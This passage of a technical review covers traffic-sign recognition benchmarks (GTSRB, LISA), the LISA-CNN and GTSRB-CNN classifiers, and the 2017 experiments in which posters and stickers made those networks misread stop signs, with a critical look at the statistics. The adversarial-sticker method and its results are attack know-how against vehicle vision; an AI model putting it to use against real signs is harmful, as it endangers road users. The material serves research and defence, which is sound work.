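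A single physical sign, a yellow diamond that gives the driver right of way, caused the most errors, more than 15% of the committee's total. About half of the sign's images were so overexposed that the yellow centre had almost disappeared, and the committee misread these. People have no trouble with this class because no other sign has that shape. The committee also misread a few signs with reflections or graffiti, and two images in which an inaccurate label had left the sign off centre, all of which people can read easily.

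Distance affected people and programs differently. The best person made no errors on images more than 45 pixels across, and the 32 people together made none above 75 pixels. The programs did worse again on the largest images, possibly because close signs move quickly across the frame and leave a blurred or double image. A driver who cannot read a distant sign waits until it is nearer, so a person on the road would have had time to correct most of the human errors that gave the committee its lead.

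Results for the smaller groups of signs call for caution. The percentages for end-of-restriction signs are all consistent with a group of 360 images, which is only 12 physical signs. The multi-scale network's 94.44% would then mean 20 errors, all of which could come from a single badly lit sign.

### Whether the machine beat people

Cireşan and colleagues write that people made twice as many errors as their committee. That is about right for the average person, who made 146 errors to the committee's 68, but the best person made only about 1.4 times as many as the committee.

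The test also put people at a disadvantage, as Stallkamp and colleagues acknowledge. Drivers see a sign grow larger as they approach it, and they know whether they are on a motorway or in a village. The participants saw one cropped image of each sign, often darker or blurrier than anything they would notice on the road, and the task was tedious. The networks, however, had trained on tens of thousands of images with the same defects.

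The team's annotators labelled the signs in the full camera images, with some help from software, and their labels serve as the benchmark's correct answers. GTSRB can therefore test whether a machine reads signs better than people who see only the cropped images, but not whether it reads them better than people who see the whole scene.

The committee's lead is also less certain than it looks. Stallkamp and colleagues checked it with McNemar's test, which considers only the images that one of the two got right and the other got wrong. If both were equally good, those images should divide about evenly between them. The test gave a probability of 1.4% that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one. (Working backwards from that figure, the person and the committee shared only about ten errors, so they were failing on almost entirely different images.)

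McNemar's test assumes that the images are independent, but GTSRB's images come in tracks of 30 showing the same sign. The committee's lead was about 30 images, the length of one track, and two or three more signs like the overexposed diamond would have erased it. If the 12,630 images were independent, the 95% margin on the committee's score would be about ±0.13 percentage points. If all 30 images of a sign always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only 421 observations, and the margin would be about ±0.7 points. The true margin is somewhere between these two figures, as is the committee's lead of 0.24 points.

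The 2011 result is good evidence that a network could match people at reading cropped still images of signs, which no earlier study had established on public data. It is also fairly good evidence that the committee read blurred speed-limit signs better than people did. It does not show that a car with such a network reads signs better than its driver.

### What GTSRB leaves out

All the video was recorded in daytime, so the benchmark contains no signs lit by headlights or street lamps. All the signs are German. The images are already cropped, so the benchmark does not test detection. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum later ran a separate competition for detection. *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* describes that competition's 900 full camera images, which contain zero to six signs each.

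Every image in GTSRB also shows a sign from one of the 43 classes, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a network can recognize that something is not a sign.

Each image counts equally toward the score, so a class affects it in proportion to how many images it has. A class that barely met the minimum of nine signs has about two signs in the test set, or 60 images. A network that got all 60 wrong and everything else right would score 99.5%, slightly more than the winning committee.

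GTSRB's scoring also counts every error equally. As a partial remedy, *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades every possible confusion between GTSRB's classes from 0 to 2 by how dangerous it is. For example, reading a speed limit of 30 as 50 gets a 2, and reading 60 as 50 gets a 1. The grades are the researchers' own judgements and don't account for location or traffic.

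### Scores since 2011

The ensemble of 20 networks reached 99.65% in 2014. *Deep Neural Network for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Arcos-García, Álvarez-García and Soria-Morillo, 2017) reported 99.71%, or about 37 errors, with a single network. The main addition to that network is the spatial transformer, a small network inside it that calculates six numbers from the image or a set of feature maps. The software uses these numbers to shift, rotate, rescale and skew the image or maps, so the following layers receive a straighter, better-centred sign with less background.

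The 99.71% is probably somewhat too high, because Arcos-García and colleagues used the 12,630 test images to choose their network. They compared eight arrangements of layers and four training algorithms, and picked the combination, out of 32, that was most accurate on those images. They then trained that network for longer and reported its score after the 21st pass through the training data. The organisers had tried to stop a more serious form of this practice in January 2011, but that August they made it possible for everyone by publishing the answers to the final test. Published answers make the benchmark convenient to use, but only the 2011 entrants were definitely tested without access to them.

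The 2017 network is at the top of the official leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*, which stopped taking submissions in July 2020. An unofficial list, HyperAI's *Traffic Sign Recognition On Gtsrb*, had the same network first in August 2025, followed by two others with 99.68% and 99.66%. The gap between first and third is about six images, a fifth of the images in one sign's track, and does not show which network would do better on new signs. For networks trained on its own images, GTSRB no longer separates good methods from each other. It is still widely used for other experiments, partly because it is free and easy to load. PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for neural networks, includes code for loading it, published in *Source code for torchvision.datasets.gtsrb*.

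The benchmark still shows differences between general-purpose models that have had no special training on signs. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, a list of the 43 classes and asked which one each image showed. They used 901 images, one from each track, which avoids near-copies. GPT-4o got 71.1% right, Qwen-VL Max 47.1% and the smaller LLaMA-3.2 11B 37.1%. CLIP, an older model that matches pictures to captions, got 18.9%. Breaking the decision into a series of simpler questions about the sign lowered accuracy, to 57.7% for GPT-4o.

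All four are far below the linear classifier of 2011, which had the benefit of training on the benchmark's own images. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what general models can do at the end of 2026.

Newer benchmarks cover what GTSRB lacks. *SignReasoner* (2026) tests vision-language models on complex signs, such as those showing directions, lanes or construction work. The best model without extra training scored 68.0% on the sign-description part of the test. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhao, Qi and colleagues merged GTSRB with many other collections into a dataset of more than a million images in 454 classes from around the world. They test separately on rare classes, crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, and regions left out of the training data.

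The larger collection may separate training and test images less well than GTSRB does. Zhao and colleagues keep each photograph on the same side of the split as its artificially altered copies, but their rule applies to single photographs, not tracks. If images from one GTSRB track end up on both sides, the main test has the flaw that the Bochum team designed its own split to avoid. The tests on left-out regions avoid this problem, so they better indicate how well a network would recognize signs absent from its training data.

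## The LISA dataset and the two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN

GTSRB contains only German signs, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a network can recognize American ones. The LISA dataset, released in 2012, provided American signs. In 2017, security researchers trained LISA-CNN on LISA and GTSRB-CNN on a modified GTSRB, and used both networks to test whether stickers could change how a network classifies a stop sign. Both became standard test subjects for research on altered signs. How much we can learn about cars from those experiments depends partly on the networks' training data and how well they classify ordinary signs.

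### Why American signs needed their own data

The United States uses its own *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* rather than the Vienna Convention. The manual defines a few hundred signs in 13 categories, and states can modify it. In their 2012 survey, Møgelmose and colleagues counted 19 states that had adopted the manual unchanged, 23 that had added a supplement and 10 that had written their own version (including the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico in the count). They also listed five public collections of sign images, none of them American.

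Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), in *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*, point out that most American signs lack the distinctive shapes and strong colours of European ones. The stop sign matches its European counterpart, and yellow warning diamonds also stand out, but most of the others are white rectangles, many with only text. A detector that looks for red circles will find German speed limit signs but miss American ones. One that looks for white rectangles will also pick up shop signs, parked vans and parking notices.

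### What LISA contains

The dataset is named after the Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles at the University of California, San Diego. According to UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, it has 7,855 annotations of 47 types of sign on 6,610 video frames. The signs range from 6 × 6 pixels, which is too small to show any lettering, to 167 × 168. The annotators recorded each sign's type, position and size, whether something partly hid it, and whether it stood on a side road. The side-road label, which has no equivalent in GTSRB, would let a developer test whether a system ignores signs meant for other drivers.

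The images vary in quality. They come from several cameras on different vehicles, and frame sizes range from 640 × 480 to 1024 × 522 pixels. When Møgelmose's team later needed colour images to train a detector, only 3,156 of the 7,855 annotations (about 40%) qualified; the rest were on greyscale images. The team recorded the images in Southern California and advised researchers interested in bad weather to use other datasets.

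The numbers of each type are even more uneven:

| Type of sign | Annotations |
|---|---|
| Stop | 1,821 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 1,085 |
| Signal ahead | 925 |
| Speed limit 35 mph | 538 |
| Speed limit 65 mph | 74 |
| Do not enter | 23 |
| Speed limit 55 mph | 2 |

The three most common sign types make up almost half the LISA dataset, while 17 of the 47 have fewer than 30 annotations each. Under GTSRB's rules, every class has at least 270 images, a number that only seven LISA types reach. Two of the 47 are labels for speed signs whose numbers the annotators evidently could not read, rather than distinct sign types.

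This imbalance affects both training and testing. Each image normally counts equally in the loss, so improving on stop signs lowers the loss far more than learning the two 55 mph signs does. If a fifth of the images go into a test set, a type with two images may not appear there. A network could then fail on every rare type and still score well. GTSRB's smallest classes have a milder version of this problem.

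### Near-copies in the training and test sets

The annotators labelled every fifth frame of the original videos, so the same physical sign can appear in several images. The recordings that the team added in 2014 have about 15 frames a second, so their labelled frames are about a third of a second apart. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers less than five metres in that time, and a sign looks much the same from 35 metres away as from 40.

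GTSRB has an official test set that keeps each physical sign's images together. The original LISA has no official test set, so each team divides the images itself, most easily at random. Suppose a sign appears in six images and a team puts a random fifth of all images into its test set. On average, a test image of that sign will have four of the other five images in the training set. The chance that all five are missing from the training set is about 1 in 3,000. The test then partly measures whether the network has memorized that particular sign, including details such as the tree behind it or a dent in its edge.

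*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this problem dataset leakage. Studies of similar data give a rough idea of its effect. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), researchers started with a clean split of driving images and deliberately leaked 10% and then 20%. The object detector's scores rose by more than 12% at each step. When they leaked more images into a split that already contained leakage, the scores never rose by more than 5%.

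Licence plates are a closer parallel because software reads them from small crops, as it does road signs. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) compares a standard split of a large plate dataset with one that keeps near-copies of training images out of the test set. Accuracy was 1.17 to 5.2 percentage points lower on the fairer split, with at least 1,800 more misread plates for one system and 8,000 more for another. Neither study used LISA, so the figures don't apply to it directly. But the reported error rates of recent networks on LISA are below 1%, and an increase of even one percentage point would more than double them.

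### A European detector on American roads

Results in German competitions in 2011 and 2013 were so good that some researchers considered sign recognition largely solved. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi checked whether that was true outside Europe in *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads* (2014). They took a detection method that had found every prohibitory sign in the German test, trained it on LISA's colour images and tested it on new recordings from California.

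The method computes ten versions of each frame, three representing colour and seven representing the strength or direction of edges. It then adds up the values in many small rectangles and passes the sums to a series of simple decision trees, which quickly reject most of the image and examine the rest more closely. The team's own version found 93% of the German prohibitory signs, so it clearly worked, though somewhat less well than the original.

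| Signs | Found | False detections per frame |
|---|---|---|
| German prohibitory signs | 93% | 0.07 |
| US stop signs | 93.6% | 0.09 |
| US warning signs | 89.2% | 0.09 |
| US speed limits | 47.7% | 1.64 |

The detector missed more than half of the speed-limit signs and raised more than three false alarms every two frames. The design of the signs is a more likely explanation than a shortage of examples, since LISA has 1,508 speed-limit annotations, not many fewer than for stop signs. Many of the missed signs were clear to a person, but a white rectangle has few features the detector could use to distinguish it.

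Tracking corrected most of the errors on the easier signs. The team's software reported a sign only after following it for more than three frames. It tracked 76 of 77 physical stop signs and 60 of 62 warning signs, with three false tracks in all. The team did not try tracking speed limit signs because the detector found too few of them.

A year later, the same team published an extension that nearly doubled LISA, adding 6,094 annotations of 35 sign types on 5,638 colour images. They recorded it on city streets in and around San Diego in spring 2014, with one camera at 1280 × 960 pixels. They annotated every frame of a separate test set, so researchers can also use it to test tracking. The extension did little to correct the imbalance among sign types. Of the 2,422 annotations in the test set, 1,151 are stop signs, and the only speed limits are 25, 30 and 45 mph.

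With the extra data, better colour correction and a newer version of the detector, Møgelmose and colleagues improved the results considerably. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 only if a detector finds every sign without false alarms. The newer detector scored 0.99 on warning diamonds and 0.96 on both stop signs and no-turn signs. On speed-limit signs, both versions scored below 0.90, though the older one had scored 0.235 on different images in 2014. The team still called white rectangular signs, which include speed-limit signs, an open problem.

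These methods predate the dominance of neural networks in detection, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The 2014 result is still good evidence that a method that works on one country's signs may not work on another's.

### LISA and the Mapillary dataset

Mapillary hosts street photographs uploaded by the public. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej et al., 2019) presents a collection of these photographs that covers almost all inhabited areas of the world.

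| | LISA (2012) | LISA extension | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 6,610 | 5,638 | 52,453, plus 47,547 partly annotated |
| Annotated signs | 7,855 | 6,094 | more than 250,000 |
| Types | 47 | 35 | 313 |
| Area | Southern California | San Diego area | worldwide |

The public part of Mapillary contains 206,388 annotated signs, but only the 66,138 that belong to one of its 313 named types are useful for training a classifier. That is about 211 signs per type, compared with 167 in LISA. The remaining Mapillary signs are still useful for training a detector, which only has to find signs.

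Mapillary's greater advantage is variety. Ertler and colleagues aimed to take 20% of the images from each of North America, Europe and Asia, 15% from each of South America and Oceania, and 10% from Africa. They included urban and rural roads and many makes of camera. They also chose images taken far apart, so that the fully annotated set would not contain many views of the same sign. The partly annotated images include neighbouring views, but only around places in the training set. The team kept the test labels private. These precautions guard against the leakage that can occur when LISA is split at random, and against the tuning to published test labels that affected GTSRB.

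North America's share of the fully annotated images would be about 10,500. That is more than the 6,610 in the original LISA dataset but fewer than in LISA and its extension combined, and it includes images from countries other than the United States. Since 2019, researchers who want only American signs have also had ARTS, which Zhao and colleagues list as having 36,187 examples in 175 classes. LISA is therefore still used in experiments on altered signs less because of its quality than because the first influential experiments used it and later researchers wanted to compare their results with those.

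### Why researchers chose road signs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) was the influential early work, by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues at the University of Michigan, the University of Washington, UC Berkeley and other institutions. They wanted to know whether someone could change a real object so that a network would misread it from many positions, and they gave four reasons for using road signs.

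One reason is that signs have simple surfaces, which leave little room to hide a change. Another is that a car views a sign from constantly changing distances and angles, in changing light, so an alteration that works in one photograph may fail in the next. An alteration that succeeds despite both difficulties is more likely to succeed on other objects.

The other two are that signs matter for road safety and that an outsider who cannot get into a car's software can easily reach a sign beside the road.

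The point about simple surfaces is the weakest of the four. Eykholt and colleagues addressed it by making their stickers look like graffiti, which people often see on signs and ignore, so they did not have to hide them. Signs are also flat and rigid, which makes them easier to print on and to model in software than a coat or a face. The changing view is a more serious obstacle, and they designed their method mainly to overcome it.

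The argument about access is right but omits the attacker's need for detailed knowledge of the network. Eykholt and colleagues computed their stickers using full knowledge of it, including its weights. They suggest that an attacker could get a close approximation by reverse-engineering a car. That may be possible, but it is much harder than putting tape on a stop sign.

Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) give another reason in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They argue that a car reads signs only with its camera, so its other sensors cannot correct a mistake. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, will detect an octagonal plate but not the word on it. A map can still correct some of these mistakes.

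Convenience probably mattered as much as any of these reasons, although it is not on the 2017 list. LISA and GTSRB were free, the images were small, and a university group could train a classifier on them quickly. Public code already existed for both networks that Eykholt and colleagues used, and printing a poster of a stop sign costs very little. Practical limits also shaped their choice of signs, since they added American stop signs to the German dataset because they had no German ones for their physical tests.

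Choosing road signs for convenience was reasonable, and it made the experiments easy for other groups to repeat. But it also means that the popularity of road signs in this research is weak evidence that sign recognition is the most vulnerable or most dangerous part of an automated car.

### LISA-CNN

Eykholt and colleagues dealt with LISA's imbalance by keeping only the 17 most common types. By the published counts, these account for 89% of the annotations. They took the network's design from CleverHans, a public library of code for testing networks against altered inputs. It has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer:

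1. The software resizes the cropped sign to 32 × 32 pixels in three colours.
2. The first layer applies 64 filters of 8 × 8 pixels. They move two pixels at a time, which halves the size of the output, so each filter produces a map of 16 × 16 numbers.
3. The second layer applies 128 filters of 6 × 6 to those maps, again moving two steps at a time, and produces maps of 6 × 6.
4. The third layer applies 128 filters of 5 × 5, moving one step at a time. Its maps measure only 2 × 2.
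5. The fully connected layer takes the resulting 512 numbers and computes a weighted sum for each of the 17 classes. Softmax turns these into shares.

The network has about 726,000 weights. It labelled 91% of its test images correctly, so it misread about one ordinary sign in eleven.

LISA-CNN has to give every sign one of its 17 labels, so it mislabels any sign outside those classes. The accuracy figure doesn't measure these errors. If the team selected the classes from the published counts, they include speed limits of 25, 30, 35 and 45 mph and the 25 mph school-zone limit, but not limits of 40, 50, 55 and 65 mph or "do not enter".

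The 17 most common classes in the published counts also include "speed limit, unreadable", with 132 images. A network that labels a blurred 35 mph sign in this class as 35 would be marked wrong, because the correct label is "unreadable". Such errors could account for some of the 9% error rate, but probably not much by themselves, since the class makes up less than 2% of the images.

### GTSRB-CNN

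The second network is larger and uses the German benchmark. Eykholt and colleagues used public code by Yadav, which is based on Sermanet and LeCun's multi-scale design. The original had two stages of filters. Yadav's has three, and the outputs of all three go to the classifier:

1. A first layer of three 1 × 1 filters mixes the red, green and blue values of each pixel in new proportions.
2. Each stage applies two layers of 5 × 5 filters and then pooling, which halves the width and height. The stages have 32, 64 and 128 filters per layer, and their final maps measure 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4.
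3. The software joins the outputs of the three stages into one list of 8,192 + 4,096 + 2,048 = 14,336 numbers.
4. Two fully connected layers of 1,024 units process the list, and a last layer produces 43 scores.

These layers have 16,571,223 weights in total, about 22 times as many as LISA-CNN. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) reports the same number for its copy of the network. Almost 90% of the weights connect the list of 14,336 numbers to the first fully connected layer, so most of the network's weights are used to combine features rather than find them.

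Because the team planned to test real stop signs and had only American ones, they replaced the German stop signs in GTSRB's training, validation and test sets with American stop signs from LISA. GTSRB-CNN therefore recognizes 42 types of German sign and one American sign, a combination that no country uses. If the network misclassifies a stop sign in Michigan as a speed limit of 80, that label refers to a German sign in kilometres per hour, which is not used on American roads.

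Stop signs look nearly the same in both countries, so the difference in cameras is a larger concern than the mixture of signs. All the other classes consist of Bochum's colour images, whereas many LISA images are greyscale and their frames have a different resolution. The network could have learned to recognize the stop class partly by these differences. The test set would not reveal this, because its stop signs also come from LISA.

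GTSRB-CNN scored 95.7% on its altered test set. It also correctly labelled all but one (99.4%) of 181 stop-sign photographs taken by Eykholt and colleagues. This is reassuring because the photographs came from neither dataset, but a network that labelled every unfamiliar-looking photograph a stop sign would also have done very well. Photographs of other American signs, or of German stop signs, would be a better check.

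### How well the two networks stand in for a car

GTSRB-CNN is about as accurate as the linear classifier that the GTSRB organisers supplied as a baseline in 2011, which scored 95.68%, and much less accurate than the average person, who scored 98.84%. The comparison is not exact, because replacing the stop signs changed the test. But stop signs are only one of 43 classes, so the change is unlikely to explain the gap of three percentage points between GTSRB-CNN and the average person.

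The network's design doesn't explain the lower accuracy either. When Pavlitska and colleagues trained the same design on the unmodified GTSRB, it reached 98.91%. Even LISA-CNN's much smaller design scored 98.13% on the German signs. The 2017 version of GTSRB-CNN probably could have been trained better, but the 2017 team only needed a working network to test stickers on and had no particular reason to raise its accuracy by a few more points.

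LISA-CNN's lower score of 91% understates how well the network reads clear pictures, because LISA includes tiny and blurred signs, some of which nobody could read. In *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), another team tested the original trained network on their own photographs of unaltered signs, and it labelled all of them correctly. Eykholt and colleagues got the same result with the unaltered signs in their tests. The network's ordinary error rate is therefore not a good explanation when it misreads a stop sign with stickers on it at close range.

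The networks omit parts of a car's sign-recognition system, which is a more serious limitation than their accuracy. Both receive images already cropped to the sign, and in the main 2017 experiments the researchers controlled the cropping by hand. A car's own crop may be off centre or include some sky. The networks also lack the tracking, thresholds and maps that a car can use to catch an error. Their results can show that a classifier misclassifies a particular image, but not whether a car using that classifier would drive past the sign.

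LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN may also be unusually easy to mislead. Pavlitska and colleagues compared them with general-purpose image networks and found that most of the others resisted altered signs better. LISA-CNN was the easiest to mislead even though it made very few errors on unaltered signs in that study, so accuracy on unaltered signs is not a good measure of resistance to altered ones. A carmaker's network could be more or less resistant than LISA-CNN, and its accuracy on unaltered signs would not show which.

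The networks are still reasonable choices for studying some questions. They use the same kinds of filters, scores and training as larger networks, and anyone can inspect every weight. A researcher who wants to know how altering a sign changes the signals inside a network can learn much more from LISA-CNN than from a sealed unit in a car.

### From trained networks to benchmarks

GTSRB is a benchmark in the usual sense, with fixed images, fixed labels and an agreed scoring method. LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN are trained networks that one team built for its own experiments and then released with its code. Other researchers adopted them to test new methods on the same target.

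The 2023 survey says that the two classifiers became standard for later studies of altered signs. However, its table of 19 studies from 2017 to 2023 lists LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN by name for only three, including the original one. Three more used the multi-scale design, and 13 used GTSRB's images, so the German data was more of a standard than either network. Some researchers still rely on LISA-CNN alone. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) justifies this by calling it the most common model for traffic-sign recognition. That may be true of papers about attacks, but it is not evidence that any car uses LISA-CNN.

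The name LISA-CNN also covers several different networks. Many teams copied the design and trained it again on their own selection of images:

| Version | Classes | Images | Accuracy on ordinary signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (2017) | 17 | not reported | 91% |
| *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks* (2019) | 16 | 4,657 | 98.69% |
| Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) | 16 | 6,834 | 99.71% |

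The choice of images explains some of the difference. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) used the 16 types with the best image quality, to avoid imbalance and extremely blurred pictures. Pavlitska and colleagues used a version of LISA prepared for *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022). That version has 6,834 images, which exactly matches the published total for the 16 most common types if the unreadable speed limits are left out. Removing that class took away some of the hardest images. Zhong and colleagues also removed images in which the sign was already dark for their own shadow tests.

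The division into training and test images could explain more. Pavlitska and colleagues report an 80:20 split but not whether they kept all the images of each sign in the same set. If they divided the images at random, near-copies of training images in the test set would have raised the score. The test set would have about 1,367 images, so an accuracy of 99.71% means four errors. The eight networks they trained on LISA each made between two and ten errors. With so few errors, one difficult sign that appears in several frames could change their ranking.

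The main results in the 2019 study come from an even smaller test set of 40 stop-sign images, all of which the network classified correctly before anyone altered them. Even if the images were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The evidence would be weaker if the images showed only a few physical signs.

These differences make results from separate papers hard to compare. If a defence kept LISA-CNN's accuracy at 95%, for example, that would be better than the original network but almost five points worse than the 2024 version. Reusing the 2017 weights avoids the problem, but it means testing every new idea on a network that misreads one LISA image in eleven.

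## Experiments with altered stop signs on the two classifiers

By 2017, researchers had often misled neural networks by changing the pixels of an image file. A few had printed the changed image and photographed it from close by, and the network still mislabeled it. Eykholt and colleagues tried the harder task of altering a real stop sign so that LISA-CNN or GTSRB-CNN would give it one particular wrong label from many distances and angles.

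*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) includes several counts and details that the final version of the study, released in 2018, leaves out.

### What the method optimised

Eykholt and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and lowered its loss by changing the sign's appearance, whereas training lowers the loss by changing the weights. They chose a wrong label, such as "speed limit 45", and used software to repeatedly adjust the sign's colours to lower the loss for that label. The software needs access to the weights to calculate how each colour change affects the network's output.

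The software searched for a single alteration that would work in every view, so it scored each candidate by its average loss over many images of the sign. The images included real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and the team added artificial variations in cropping and brightness. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the chosen label's share, which grows quickly as the share approaches zero. If an alteration gives "speed limit 45" a share of 99% in half the views and 1% in the rest, its average loss is about 2.3. An alteration that gives the label 60% in every view has an average loss of about 0.5, so it scores much better.

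Two other terms in the score penalised large changes and colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The software could change only the sign, since an attacker cannot control the trees or buildings behind it.

The team altered stop signs in three ways: with a full-size poster that looks like a faded stop sign, with stickers that spell "love" and "hate" like graffiti, and with plain blocks that could pass for street art. All three are visible, and the team left testing whether people would dismiss them as vandalism to later work.

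### Photographs and drives

For the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Five photographs were from 5 feet, at angles from straight on to 60°. Three were from 10 feet and two each from 15 and 20 feet, at smaller angles. The last three were straight on, one each from 25, 30 and 40 feet.

For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car and started recording about 250 feet from the sign. They drove straight towards it at up to 20 mph, stopped recording when they had passed it, and ran every tenth frame through the network. Using every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference. The final paper describes this as driving towards an intersection, but Evtimov and colleagues explain that the drives took place in a mostly empty car park, where a team member held the sign.

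The team repeated both tests with a clean sign, which they needed to calculate the success rate. The rate counts only the views in which the network labelled the clean sign correctly, and is the percentage of those in which it gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label. If a network misreads even a clean sign from some position, its misreading of the altered sign from there is no evidence that the alteration had any effect. For example, if the network had read the clean sign correctly in 12 of the 15 views and given the altered sign the chosen label in nine of those 12, the success rate would be 75%.

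The results for both networks covered all 15 views. LISA-CNN labelled the clean stop sign correctly in every photograph, with an average confidence of 96.8%, and in every sampled frame of the drives.

A targeted success rate counts only the wrong label that the experimenter chose, while an untargeted rate counts any wrong label. The untargeted rate is often the better measure of danger, because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a "keep right" sign may fail to stop whether or not anyone planned the mistake.

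### Results

The chosen label was "speed limit 45" for LISA-CNN and "speed limit 80" for GTSRB-CNN.

| Network and alteration | Photographs with the chosen label | Photographs with any wrong label | Drive-by frames with the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, poster | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 |
| LISA-CNN, graffiti-like stickers | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | no drive reported |
| LISA-CNN, block stickers | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
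| GTSRB-CNN, block stickers | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

The graffiti-like stickers failed only at close range, four times at 5 feet and once at 10 feet. They succeeded in all seven photographs taken from 15 feet or farther. The block stickers also failed at close range in the drives, where both networks recognized the stop sign only within about 5 feet. Evtimov and colleagues point out that a car could not react in time at that distance. A majority vote over the frames would not have helped either, because the networks gave most of them the same wrong label.

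The sampled frames seem to overrepresent the last few feet of the approach. A car at a steady 20 mph covers the last 5 feet in about a sixth of a second. At 30 frames a second, the team's samples would have been a third of a second apart, so at most one would have fallen within that distance. The attack failed in five frames there, which suggests that the car was moving very slowly. If so, the 84.8% attack success rate would have been higher at a steady speed, since fewer frames would have come from the last few feet.

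GTSRB-CNN's misclassifications had much higher confidence than LISA-CNN's. LISA-CNN's average confidence in "speed limit 45" was 81% for the poster, 62% for the block stickers and 48% for the graffiti. With the block stickers, it never exceeded 79%, so a car with a threshold of 80% would have rejected all 15 readings. The car would have ignored the false speed limit but also missed the stop sign. Ten of GTSRB-CNN's 12 "speed limit 80" readings had a confidence above 80%, and the three from the greatest distances were at 99%.

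The team also altered the arrow on a "right turn" warning sign so that LISA-CNN would label it "stop". The classifier did so in 11 of 15 photographs, a targeted success rate of 73%. It gave the other four different wrong labels, so the untargeted rate was 100%. Its confidence was low throughout, and in one photograph "stop" was the top label at only 13%.

To find out whether the method worked only on small sign classifiers, the team tried it on Inception-v3, a much larger network that classifies everyday objects. With stickers added, the network classified a microwave oven as a "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs and a coffee mug as a "cash machine" in 10 of 14. The method therefore doesn't depend on a peculiarity of LISA-CNN, although later tests found LISA-CNN unusually easy to mislead.

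### How much 15 photographs can show

A result of 12 out of 15 is 80%, but with so few photographs the true rate could be very different. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%. For 10 out of 15, it runs from 38% to 88%, and for 15 out of 15, from 78% to 100%.

The difference between 15 and 12 successes is too small to show that GTSRB-CNN resists block stickers better than LISA-CNN. If the two networks were equally easy to mislead, a difference at least that large would still appear in about 22% of such comparisons.

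These intervals are calculated as if the photographs were a random sample of views, but the team chose the positions, and a third of them were 5 feet from the sign. All 15 photographs in a set also show the same copy of the same alteration. The results give some evidence of how the network classifies one altered sign from different places, but very little of how often a second attempt, with a new sign and new stickers, would succeed.

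The drives have the same problem, and it is worse. The frames come from two consecutive videos of one sign, and neighbouring frames look much alike. An interval that treats them as independent, which for 28 frames out of 33 runs from 68% to 95%, is therefore too narrow. Twenty drives past several signs, on different days, would have been far more informative than extra frames from the same two videos.

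### Weak points of the experiment

Eykholt and colleagues chose to assume a fully informed attacker because a defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against a less informed one. This assumption is sensible for testing defences, but it makes the success rates a poor estimate of what an outsider could do to a car. The team computed separate stickers for each network and did not establish whether an alteration would work on a network whose weights the attacker did not have.

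Cropping matters more than it might seem. The hand-cropped images in the main tests matched the ones that the software had used to compute the alteration. The team later repeated the block-sticker test with partly random crops that still contained most of the sign:

| Network | Chosen label, hand crop | Chosen label, random crop | Any wrong label, random crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 70% | 90% |
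| GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 60% | 100% |

Looser cropping made it harder to produce the chosen label, but the networks still misread the sign nearly every time. Some of those errors may have come from the cropping rather than the stickers, since the team did not report how often the networks misread a clean sign with random crops.

Evtimov and colleagues also adjusted the physical stickers by hand during testing, and they credit these adjustments for the reported success rates. If they made the adjustments after looking at the same 15 positions, the stationary scores are probably somewhat too high for new positions, because the stickers would have been fitted to the positions used to score them. The drives partly check for this because they include many other distances.

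The experiment compared the altered signs only with clean signs, not with signs carrying ordinary stickers of the same size, so it can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the targeted results, because LISA-CNN has 16 wrong labels for a stop sign and the block stickers produced the chosen one 15 times out of 15.

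The tests used short distances and low speeds. Evtimov and colleagues put the minimum stopping distance from 30 mph at about 45 feet, which is farther from the sign than any of the stationary photographs were taken. At ordinary town speeds, only the drive-by frames cover the distances at which a car could read the sign and still stop in time, and the team made those drives at no more than 20 mph.

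Evtimov and colleagues recorded the video from a car and processed it afterwards. They did not test the car itself, and they explicitly put the rest of its control system outside the scope of their work.

### The dispute over detectors

The most pointed criticism came from Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois, who had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in July 2017. They argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that an alteration works only at the distance where the camera resolves its pattern in the right way. The pattern in the image changes as a car approaches, so the stop sign should still be recognizable in most frames, and a majority vote across frames should correct any errors in the rest.

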